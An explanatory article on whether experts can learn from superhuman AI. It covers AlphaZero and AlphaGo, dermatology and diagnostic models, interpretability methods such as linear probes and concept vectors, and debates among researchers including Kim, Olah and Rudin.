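# Learning from superhuman AI: extracting knowledge from game-playing and diagnostic models and teaching it to experts

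## What it means to learn from a model that outperforms people

Learning from superhuman AI means trying to find out what a neural network has learned that human experts have not, and then teaching it to them. A superhuman model beats the best people at a stated task under stated test conditions. The clearest examples play board games. Researchers also hope to learn from such models in medicine, where networks analyze skin photographs and scans, and a new diagnostic sign would be more valuable than a new chess plan. The work depends on experiments with human learners and on interpretability, a family of methods for finding out what a trained network represents and how it reaches its outputs.

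The usual example is a move in Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone so oddly that professional commentators thought it was a mistake. Lee needed 15 minutes to answer it, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017). In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. Experts could eventually see that the move had worked, but at first they could not explain it. With an explanation, they would have known which feature of the position called for the move and in what other positions they should try something like it.

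Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in game four, the only game he won. So the figure measures how unusual a move is among human players, and is weak evidence of whether a machine was needed to find it.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaGo started from games between human experts, while its successor AlphaZero started from only the rules. Most research on extracting game knowledge has used AlphaZero or programs like it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero as a program with two parts.

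One part is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f(s), where p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v estimates how the game will end, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

The other part is Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result raises or lowers the estimated value of every move that led there. Suppose the network gives a quiet queen retreat a probability of only 2 per cent. The search tries it once or twice, finds that the positions that follow keep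 receiving high values, and returns to it more and more often. The program plays the retreat because it ends up with more visits than any other move.

AlphaZero trains by playing itself. Each finished game yields a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1, and each search yields a list of visit shares, π. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the parameters from growing large. The first term is the error in the forecast of the result. The second pulls the network's first guess towards the move that the search preferred after looking ahead. Over many games the findings of the search therefore sink into the network, and what once took a long look-ahead becomes an immediate judgement. This is a good part of the reason for expecting to find chess knowledge in the network at all.

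After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish was easier for a person to read. That version evaluated a position by adding up weighted features that people had written by hand, such as pawn structure and king safety, and anyone could open the program and look at the list. AlphaZero has only parameters, with no such list to read.

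### How a classifier turns a photograph into a diagnosis

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three colour intensities for each pixel. Early layers of the network typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and larger shapes, and the last layer gives one score for each possible diagnosis. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which makes the outputs positive and ensures they add up to one. For a photograph of a dark spot, the output might be melanoma 0.62, ordinary mole 0.25, and small amounts for everything else. Training uses photographs with known diagnoses and adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the right one. This does not guarantee that 62 of every 100 spots given a melanoma probability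 of 0.62 are melanomas, so someone has to check that separately.

This procedure doesn't limit the network to the features in a dermatology textbook. The network may learn a sign that no doctor has described, or it may learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but has no valid link to the disease, such as a ruler that doctors tend to lay beside spots they already suspect. The output looks the same in both cases, so people want to examine the network's internal workings.

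Inside the model, researchers find activations, the hundreds or thousands of numbers that each layer produces for an input such as a chess position or a photograph. A concept vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that represents one idea, such as "space" in chess, the area of the board that a side controls. To find this vector, a researcher can collect positions where White has plenty of space and positions where White has little, then look for the direction that best separates the two groups' activations. To check a new position for the concept, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry in the concept vector and adds up the products. A high total means that the concept is strongly present. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) use vectors of this kind in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They concede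 that representing ideas as straight directions is a strong assumption and that they may miss ideas that do not fit it, though the assumption has held up across a surprising range of networks.

A heat map, or saliency map, is a simpler tool. It colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output, often by estimating how much the probability of a diagnosis would change if each pixel changed slightly. It shows where the influence came from, but not which feature there was responsible. Red along the edge of a mole could reflect an irregular border, an odd colour or a blur in the photograph. Heat maps also suit images better than board games, because AlphaZero's input consists partly of yes-or-no entries, and an entry such as "there is a knight here" can't meaningfully change by a small amount.

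### Three sources of superiority

A model can outperform people in ways they cannot learn from. Schut and colleagues separate three sources of superhuman performance: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Stockfish's search of 70 million positions a second is mostly an example of the first, and the only thing human players can learn from it is to calculate more, which they already know to do. The second source is more promising. Every strong chess player understands attacking on one wing and regrouping on the other, but a program may combine the two in positions where a person would never consider it. The third would be an idea that players have no word for. Schut and colleagues group the last two as superhuman knowledge, which is sensible because a new idea is hard to distinguish from a new combination of old ones, even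 in human inventions.

The three are hard to tell apart from a model's outputs alone. Lee Sedol had thought that AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but move 37 changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He may well have been right, but AlphaGo combined networks with search, and the move alone does not show which was responsible. One rough check is to switch off the search and see whether the network still favours the move. If it does, the activations contain at least something to look for.

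Schut and colleagues describe the problem with two overlapping sets. M contains the machine's concepts and the abilities that come with them, and H contains the same for people. The overlap, M∩H, holds what both have, such as the value of a rook, while H−M holds what only people have. M−H is machine-unique knowledge, meaning useful knowledge that a model has and people lack. Their prominent example is move 37. They complain that interpretability research has concentrated on the overlap. This happens because a researcher who searches a network for each concept on a list of human concepts can find only concepts already on the list.

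Dividing knowledge into what people know (H) and what the model knows (M) is useful but a little too simple. H depends on whose knowledge is counted. Something new to a family doctor may be routine to a specialist. It is a discovery only if it is new to every living doctor, though it may still be worth teaching to the family doctor. Chess is a convenient case because centuries of books and recorded games give a fair estimate of what players as a group know. Even with a superhuman model, H−M, what people know and the model doesn't, is not empty. Lee found move 78 against AlphaGo, and people have since found ways to beat Go programs far stronger than AlphaGo was.

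### How far "superhuman" holds today

Programs clearly outperform people at chess and Go. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and programs have pulled further ahead since. No scientist had managed to write down good rules of thumb for Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Go programs surpassed the best players once they learned from games instead. Superior performance is also easy to check in games because the rules determine who wins.

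Medicine has no such scoreboard, and claims that a model outperforms doctors depend heavily on the test. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024), which introduced a model called PanDerm, describes deep learning as "often matching or surpassing dermatologists". *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, *JAMA Dermatology*, June 2026) reports a harder trial of PanDerm. The trial used 1,117 cases, deliberately including rare and atypical growths and pictures of uneven quality, and 652 physicians each diagnosed samples of 100, choosing among nine diagnostic categories. Physicians with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2 per cent of the time. The best model, a version of PanDerm that saw only dermoscopic images (close-ups through a lit magnifier), reached 72.2 per cent, and an older,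 first-generation network reached 56.7 per cent. Physicians with under a year's experience reached 59.1 per cent, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

On this test, PanDerm was about as good as a mid-career dermatologist, not superhuman. It did better than the physicians when the task was only to separate benign from malignant growths, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against their 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malignant growths caught and the share of benign ones cleared. Most of the model's lead came from clearing 94 per cent of the benign growths, while the physicians cleared 65 per cent. The most experienced physicians still missed the fewest cancers, and a doctor who would rather do a needless biopsy than miss a melanoma is not wrong to be cautious.

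Another result also belongs in H−M. A second version of PanDerm also received ordinary photographs and patient details, and its accuracy fell to 66.3 per cent. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that human readers, by contrast, benefit from clinical context. They say the model's accuracy probably fell because the clinical photographs in the test were more distant and more cluttered than those in the training data. The readers were mostly French and the patients mostly of European origin, so these percentages may not apply to other clinics.

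Systems built on language models, which work from written case notes, have outperformed doctors by a wider margin. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors. It starts with a short description of a patient, asks for further details and tests, and then gives a diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* it was right 83.2 per cent of the time, against 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency department cases the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The study compared the system with individual generalists, not specialists or teams, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation cannot establish what would happen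 to patients.

An earlier study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), came closer to ordinary hospital work. It gave OpenAI's model o1 and two attending physicians the written records of 76 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital, as they stood at three points in each case. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing their source, which they could rarely guess. At first triage, with the least information, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1 per cent of cases, and the two physicians did so in 55.3 and 50.0 per cent. By admission to a ward, the scores were 81.6, 78.9 and 69.7 per cent, so the better physician had nearly caught up. Everyone worked from text alone, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that such designs make physicians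 play on the AI's "home turf", without a patient to look at or listen to. The objection is fair if the question is whether AI can replace doctors, but it matters less for learning from the model, because a better way of reading case notes would be worth having even if reading them is only part of the job.

The journal cases are less suited to finding machine-unique knowledge, because doctors had already worked out the answers and published them. A system that gets them right has shown a command of medicine beyond that of the generalists in the comparison, but every diagnosis was already in H, if H means the knowledge of the profession as a whole. Physicians scored 36 per cent on these cases when they could consult textbooks and online references and 22 per cent when they could not, so much of the task is plainly access to existing knowledge. The system may have a better strategy for deciding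 what to ask next, and that strategy could be new, but the accuracy figures do not establish this. An image network that learns from biopsy results is a better place to look, because the biopsy can confirm a pattern in the photograph that no doctor has noticed.

### When knowledge counts as usable

In 1988 the British computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning, which can be used to judge whether people have learned anything from a model. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the same data alone. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes these grades and adds that the field went on to pursue accuracy at the expense of comprehensibility, which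 is harder to measure.

By this classification, AlphaZero and PanDerm are weak learners, no matter how well they perform. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration of the third grade, in 2018, using a program that learns logical rules. Their participants could not reliably work out a relation between objects from the examples, but they could apply the program's rule to new cases once they were given it. Machines can fail to meet this standard. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations from language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching people an active learning strategy.

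On a strict reading, Michie's third grade includes the second, so the machine would have to put its knowledge into symbols before teaching it. Teaching doesn't seem to require that. Chess coaches teach with positions, as Schut and colleagues did when they tested AlphaZero's concepts on four grandmasters. Without that requirement, Michie's test gives a workable definition of usable knowledge. Something taken from a model is usable if people who are taught it do better on new cases than they would have by studying the same material without the model's help.

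Learning from a model means doing better without it. Assisted performance is how well a person does while seeing the model's output, and unaided performance is how well the same person does on new cases without it. Most medical studies measure assisted performance, which can rise without any learning. In a set of patient-management cases that Brodeur and colleagues reuse from an earlier trial, physicians with ordinary resources had a median score of 34 per cent, physicians with the language model GPT-4 scored 41, and GPT-4 on its own scored 42. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, suspects that the doctors may have deferred to the model's answer instead of thinking for themselves. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong.

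The suspicion is reasonable, but a second set of cases in the same paper provides evidence against it. On six diagnostic puzzles, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76, and physicians without it scored 74, so the physicians seem to have had access to better answers and mostly not used them. Neither set of cases included a group of physicians who worked with GPT-4 first and then faced new cases without it, which would have been necessary to show whether any of them had learned something.

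## Arguments over whether such models hold knowledge people can use

Researchers disagree about whether the skill of a model like AlphaZero has a form that people could learn. Some expect to find ideas inside the network that experts could pick up with a little help. Others suspect that the skill is mostly a mass of small facts that nobody could summarise. A third group thinks that, at least in medicine, people often don't need to build models they can't interpret.

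### Knowledge just beyond the expert

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the optimists. She, Schut and their co-authors on the AlphaZero teaching study hypothesise that there is machine-unique knowledge, which machines have and people lack, and that people can learn it. To explain how people could learn it, they draw on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. A child who can add, for example, is ready to learn multiplication but not calculus. By the same reasoning, the best pupil for AlphaZero is a world-class grandmaster, whose knowledge is closest to its own.

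AlphaZero's knowledge may be too far from human knowledge for people to use, but Schut and colleagues conjecture a reason it might not be. They suggest that human players learn early which ideas matter in which kinds of position, and that this habit stops them from considering others. AlphaZero had no teacher, so it formed its own links between positions and ideas. In one of their examples, most players would continue an attack on a weakened king, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Any grandmaster understands both plans but lacks a sense of when the second is better. Grandmasters could plausibly learn that from examples, even if nobody can put it into words. Hall and Vold take a similar view of Go in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*. They want people to treat AI as a teacher and study how AlphaGo won, because it found strategies that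 players did not know they were missing.

The zone of proximal development is hard to measure in advance. A concept counts as inside the zone if grandmasters learn it and outside if they don't, so neither result can disprove the theory. Schut and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping only concepts that they can first teach to another AI agent. But success with the concepts that pass this filter is weak evidence about the ones that fail, which may be most of AlphaZero's knowledge.

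Chess may also suit the approach unusually well, partly because a grandmaster can win with an idea they can't describe. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle, and that scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they could not fully explain to their peers.

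### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, had a more ambitious plan. Hubinger (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which draws on long conversations with Olah but warns that the account is Hubinger's own interpretation. At the time, most people worried about advanced AI assumed that it would consist of agents, systems that take actions in the world, even though agents with the wrong goals could be dangerous. Olah asked whether people could instead use networks as microscopes, by training a network to predict some body of data, inspecting what it had learned, and then acting on that knowledge themselves rather than having the network act.

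Olah's example is Google Translate. An ordinary user types a sentence and gets a translation. A linguist with a microscope would have little use for the translation, but could look inside the network and see everything it had to learn about the two languages to translate between them.

To extract knowledge from a network, someone has to be able to read it. Olah compares this task to running a compiler backwards. A compiler turns code that people can read into machine code that they can't, and he hopes to turn a network into readable code. He thinks this is possible because networks seem to learn meaningful features, which researchers could identify neuron by neuron with enough work. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. A scientist with a specific question could look up the relevant part, but the code would be much less useful to a chess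 player, who has to rely on memory during a game.

Olah also theorizes that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are harder. In his view, the larger ones lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they represent confused versions instead. Stronger models become clearer again. He found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expects this trend to continue until models reach roughly human level, after which their concepts will stay clear but become increasingly alien.

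This is a problem for learning from superhuman models, because the theory predicts that models become harder to understand just as they become worth learning from. Hubinger suspects that this decline in interpretability comes from assuming an unaided human reader, and that a person with AI assistance could understand more advanced models. If so, microscope AI might still work as a safety plan, but the assistance would help less with teaching, where people have to learn the knowledge themselves.

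Studying a network to learn about its subject can also mislead. In an earlier essay, Olah compared networks to telescopes and noted that a scratch on the lens is highly visible, but a flaw in a medical network may not be. If the network has learned that rulers lie beside suspicious moles, even a perfect interpretation of it will reveal a fact about how doctors take photographs, and someone still has to work out that this is not a fact about cancer.

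Olah concedes that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents. This seriously weakens a plan to replace agents, but it matters little to a doctor who only wants to know what patterns a network has learned to detect.

### Skill with no short explanation

A pessimist can accept that AlphaZero's network contains knowledge and still doubt that anyone could learn it. AlphaZero's strength may come from search plus an enormous number of small regularities, each of which applies to a few positions and helps very little. For example, a certain pawn move might be slightly better than usual when the dark-squared bishops are gone and the rook is on a particular file. A player could memorise a hundred such facts and hardly improve.

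The argument is really about compression. Let T be the complete table of right answers in some domain, and let R be a rule that gets many of them right. Someone who has the rule can reconstruct the table from

L(R) + L(T | R)

where L(R) is the length of the rule and L(T | R) is the length of the corrections needed wherever the rule fails. A good explanation makes this sum much smaller than the table. The method for long multiplication fits on a page and replaces an endless list of products. For a table of random numbers, no rule saves anything. The pessimist suspects that chess beyond the human level is closer to the random table than chess teachers would like.

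AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes the related argument that neural networks in general, like other complex systems, do not reduce easily to simple mechanisms. It notes that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will understand a network neuron by neuron, but a weaker reason to doubt that people can learn from one. Meteorologists do use large-scale concepts, such as fronts and areas of low pressure, and equivalent concepts from a chess model would be useful to players.

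### What a perfect chess table taught an expert

Chess has a nearly pure case of right answers without reasons. An endgame tablebase is a file that lists every possible position with a given small set of pieces, together with the result of perfect play. A program builds it backwards from the end of the game:

1. It marks every position in which Black is checkmated as a win for White.
2. It marks each position with White to move as a win if at least one move leads to a position already marked.
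3. It marks each position with Black to move as a win for White if every legal move leads to a position already marked.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until a pass adds nothing new.

The program marks Black's wins the same way, and the remaining positions are draws. It also records the pass on which it marked each position, which gives the number of moves the win takes. The finished table allows perfect play but contains only results and move counts, not ideas.

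In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built such a table for king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess theorists had considered this ending a draw, but the table showed that the bishops generally win if one ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The table held knowledge that players had lacked, and anyone could query it, but it contained no explanation of how the win worked.

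Donald Michie, whose three grades of machine learning supply the test of usable knowledge, saw this as a chance for an experiment. From April 1984 to October 1985 he worked with A. J. Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, who studied the ending with Thompson's database and then took tests on it. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar and report that he achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the whole ending. The experiment had one subject and no comparison group, and "partial" could mean many things. Still, Roycroft fell short of full mastery even though the ending has only five pieces and the database's answers were perfect.

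Michie and Hayes-Michie moved on to a harder ending, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions even after removing mirror images. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest wins in the database and asked them to divide it into phases, in effect explaining what White was trying to do in each. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed the poor response to awe at the problem's complexity, though the grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying. Experts also play far from perfectly in endings they think they understand. A typical textbook covers queen against rook in a few pages, but Jansen showed in 1992 that even world-class grandmasters regularly make errors that stretch the win to about four times its optimal length.

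But perfect play is a much higher standard than useful knowledge. A Spectator chess columnist recalls in *Brace of bishops* that he won with two bishops against a knight when theorists still considered the ending a draw. He had "no idea what the correct strategy was" and tried to crowd the enemy king and knight into a corner. He won the knight in 25 moves, half the number the rules allowed. His human opponent presumably defended imperfectly, as most opponents do. In the formula's terms, he used a very short R without the corrections.

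A tablebase is also a poor model of a neural network, because it has an entry for every position and so never needs to generalise. AlphaZero constantly encounters positions it has never seen, and it has far fewer parameters than there are chess positions, so it has to rely on regularities of some kind. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* defends a general version of this reply. It grants that a network's workings could in principle be hidden from any method of detection, but argues that the algorithms networks actually learn are a special class and are not scrambled to that degree, so there is structure to find. These arguments do little to show that a person could hold enough of that structure in mind to play better.

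Michie drew a hopeful conclusion from his own experiments. He believed that experts cannot put most of their skill into words, and that they can express a smaller share of it as tasks get harder. Masters get round this by showing apprentices a careful sequence of examples. Michie wanted programs that would study a database, invent the intermediate concepts that people had failed to find, and then teach those concepts. Michie and Hayes-Michie credit Stephen Muggleton with the first fully successful algorithms for the structuring part of this work. Muggleton later led the 2018 experiment that first met Michie's third grade.

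### Physics that physicists cannot follow

Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Newsroom America reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because for him the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. An AI model has already found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, the instruments that pick up tiny ripples in space, but according to Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*, nobody understands why the design works.

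Models are able enough to make such cases more common. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju, who asked colleagues for unpublished findings to use as problems. Each problem takes a leading physicist about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60 per cent, and by the time the set was complete GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent. People had already solved all of these problems, so the test doesn't measure how often a model's solution will be beyond people. But a model that does this well will soon be working mainly on problems that no one has solved.

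Krenn's standard is stricter than Kim's. A grandmaster who plays better after a lesson has learned something by Michie's test, even if they can't say what. An astronomer using a detector that no one can explain can observe more of the universe, but by Krenn's standard has gained no new understanding of detectors.

The incomprehension may be less permanent than it seems. The commentators who called move 37 a mistake could see its point by the end of the game. A detector design is easier to study than a single move in a lost game, because physicists can simulate it, remove a mirror and see what gets worse. Krenn hopes for tools, perhaps built with AI, that would break such solutions into manageable chunks. These will help if a person can also grasp how the chunks fit together, but ten thousand chunks would pose the same problem as the Linux kernel in Olah's comparison.

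### Building a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often create this problem for themselves. Her view goes back to a project with Con Edison, which supplies New York's electricity. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), she recalls that the data included barely comprehensible repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1880s, and that a black-box model trained on them recommended repairs that made no sense. She switched to very simple models that the engineers could read. The engineers spotted errors in both the models and the data and helped fix them, and accuracy rose above anything the black boxes had reached.

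Her general argument starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If L(f) is the average error of a model f, and f* is the best model available, the Rashomon set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

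where ε is a small loss of accuracy that the user is willing to accept. When this set is large, Rudin argues, it often includes a model simple enough to read. A hospital could then use that one and would have nothing to extract.

Noise in the data enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. Suppose a fifth of the labels in a medical data set are wrong at random. A model with a true error rate of e will then have a measured error rate of 0.2 + 0.6e. A complex model with a true error rate of 5 per cent will measure 23 per cent, and a simple one with a true error rate of 10 per cent will measure 26 per cent, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. If each model is tested on 500 cases, chance alone typically moves the gap by almost three points, which makes the difference hard to detect. Noise also hurts the complex model during training, because that model has more capacity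 to memorise the wrong labels. Rudin and her collaborators have proved, under general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

The example also shows where the argument could go wrong, because its complex model is better and the noisy labels only hide this. If doctors replaced the bad labels with biopsy results, the model's lead would return. Chess has no such noise, because the rules settle every result. In a chess version of this contest between readable and complex models, the readable program, Stockfish, lost to AlphaZero.

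Medical images are a harder test for Rudin than loan decisions or repair tickets, because no short formula works directly on millions of pixels. Her group built AsymMirai, a simplified version of a network called Mirai. Mirai uses a woman's mammograms to estimate her risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's early layers, which turn each image into a grid of features, but replaces the complicated later layers with a comparison of the left and right breasts, location by location. It treats a large difference as a sign of higher risk, and a radiologist can see which two patches of tissue produced the score.

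AsymMirai predicted cancer nearly as well as Mirai. This supports a good part of Rudin's case, because it suggests that much of what Mirai does comes down to one idea that can be stated in a sentence. But the early layers are as opaque as before, so a radiologist can see where the network detects a difference between the breasts but not exactly what that difference is. The group also started from Mirai to build AsymMirai, so their approach looks to me more like a very good way of extracting knowledge from a black box than an alternative to doing so.

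The Rashomon effect is a reason for caution under the other positions too, because a feature that matters to one good model may be irrelevant to another that is equally good. Rudin therefore recommends checking which features matter across the whole set of good models. A researcher who finds a new diagnostic sign inside a single network should do the same. But even a sign that every good model uses could be a shortcut if the models all learned from the same photographs.

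### What each position predicts

People who hold these positions would expect different results from an experiment. Suppose researchers extract what they can from a superhuman model and teach it to one group of experts, while a second group studies the same material without the model's help. Both groups then face new cases unaided.

| Position | What the experiment should find | What would count against it |
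|---|---|---|
| Kim | Experts who learn the model's concepts beat the second group on new cases, and beginners gain less from the same lessons | No gain for experts on any concept, even those that passed the filter |
| Olah | Inspecting the network yields true facts that its outputs alone did not reveal, with more effort as models pass human level | Inspection yields only known facts and shortcuts |
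| The pessimist | Gains are small and vanish on cases unlike the lessons | A handful of concepts closes much of the gap between expert and model |
| Krenn | Experts can use some solutions correctly but cannot explain why they work | Experts, perhaps with better tools, can derive those solutions from principles they know |
| Rudin | On noisy medical data a readable model matches the black box, so experts can learn from it directly | The black box keeps a clear lead on clean labels after serious attempts to match it |

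Kim and the pessimist could both be right. Grandmasters might learn several of AlphaZero's concepts, but those concepts might account for only one per cent of its advantage over them. A rise in the grandmasters' scores would confirm that some knowledge unique to machines is teachable. To challenge the pessimist's view, researchers would also have to measure how much of the gap the lessons had closed.

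## What has been found inside chess and Go networks

Part of this disagreement is about what the networks contain, which researchers can check directly. They have searched AlphaZero and two open-source programs modelled on it, Leela Chess Zero and the Go program KataGo, for ideas that players would recognise, signs of calculation, and mistakes. Most of these studies didn't try to teach anyone what they found, so they can show that the networks contain knowledge but not that people could use it.

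### Linear probing

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small model that tries to read one concept from a layer's activations. Take the bishop pair, the small advantage of still having both bishops. A researcher would:

1. Collect chess positions and label each one 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 if not.
2. Feed the positions to the trained network and record the activations z at one layer.
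3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that w · z + b comes as close as possible to the labels, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Test the fitted probe on positions that played no part in the fitting.

For yes-or-no concepts, an extra function converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The fitted w is a concept vector for the bishop pair. A good score in step 4 means that the layer holds the information in a form that simple addition can recover.

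The score means little without comparisons, because some concepts are easy to read from the board itself. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to the raw input and to an untrained network with random parameters. If the probe scores as well on either of these, training has not made the concept easier to read.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes on a large scale to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and labelled them automatically, using Stockfish's hand-written evaluation features and 116 concepts they programmed themselves. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and, for continuous concepts, tested them on a further 30,000. They repeated the probing at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points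 during training, so they could plot where and when each concept appeared.

The probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero, although it had not been trained on human games. They could detect, for example, whether the player was in check, whether the opponent threatened mate in one and whether a pawn was pinned to the king. In many cases, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Within the trained network, accuracy typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off.

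In a separate analysis, the researchers tested which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, mattered from early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. When the researchers predicted the evaluation from differences in piece counts alone, the implied piece values settled close to those in beginners' books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, watched games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results, and he too thought that it learned material first and then king safety.

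Some of Stockfish's measures became harder to find in AlphaZero's network as it grew stronger. The probe for threats improved during training and then got worse, and late in training Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers. The worsening threat probe could mean that AlphaZero developed a better concept of a threat than the one Stockfish's programmers wrote down, which would be knowledge worth extracting. It could also mean that AlphaZero still represents the old concept, but in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

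Probing can only find concepts that someone has thought to label, so McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. Non-negative matrix factorisation takes a large table of activations, Z, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables,

Z ≈ W · F

with no negative numbers in either. Each row of F is a pattern of activations, and W records how strongly each pattern appears at each place on the board. Since nothing can be subtracted, the patterns often correspond to recognisable parts. Several of them did make sense to a chess player, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. The human concepts had mostly levelled off by then too. If AlphaZero has ideas that people lack, the later layers look like a good place to search for them, though some of what happens there may just be the business of choosing a move.

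The study also gives a reason not to treat one network's move preferences as facts about chess. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening. Two of the runs gave about 90 per cent of their probability to the Berlin Defence, and the other two gave more than 85 per cent to a pawn move. Many experts consider the two replies equally good, but someone who studied only one run might have concluded that AlphaZero had shown one to be better.

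### Is a concept in use?

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlation, not causation. For example, one concept they tested was Stockfish's imbalance measure, which scores the mixture of pieces each side has. A probe can read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the end of the shared part of the network, and it contributes almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. The early layers therefore contain information that the evaluation apparently does not depend on.

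Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out whether it uses a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find a feature's direction in a language model, removed that direction from the activations and measured how much performance changed. If performance stays the same, the feature is probably a by-product that the model doesn't use. The most thorough experiments of this kind on a chess network have tested whether it works out future moves.

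### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

McGrath and colleagues noticed a hint that AlphaZero's network looks ahead a little, although looking ahead is the search's job and the network was supposed to supply something more like intuition. In the 12 positions where their probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen during an exchange.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela with its search switched off. Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads copy information between squares. Jenner and colleagues could therefore test whether the squares of future moves were especially important.

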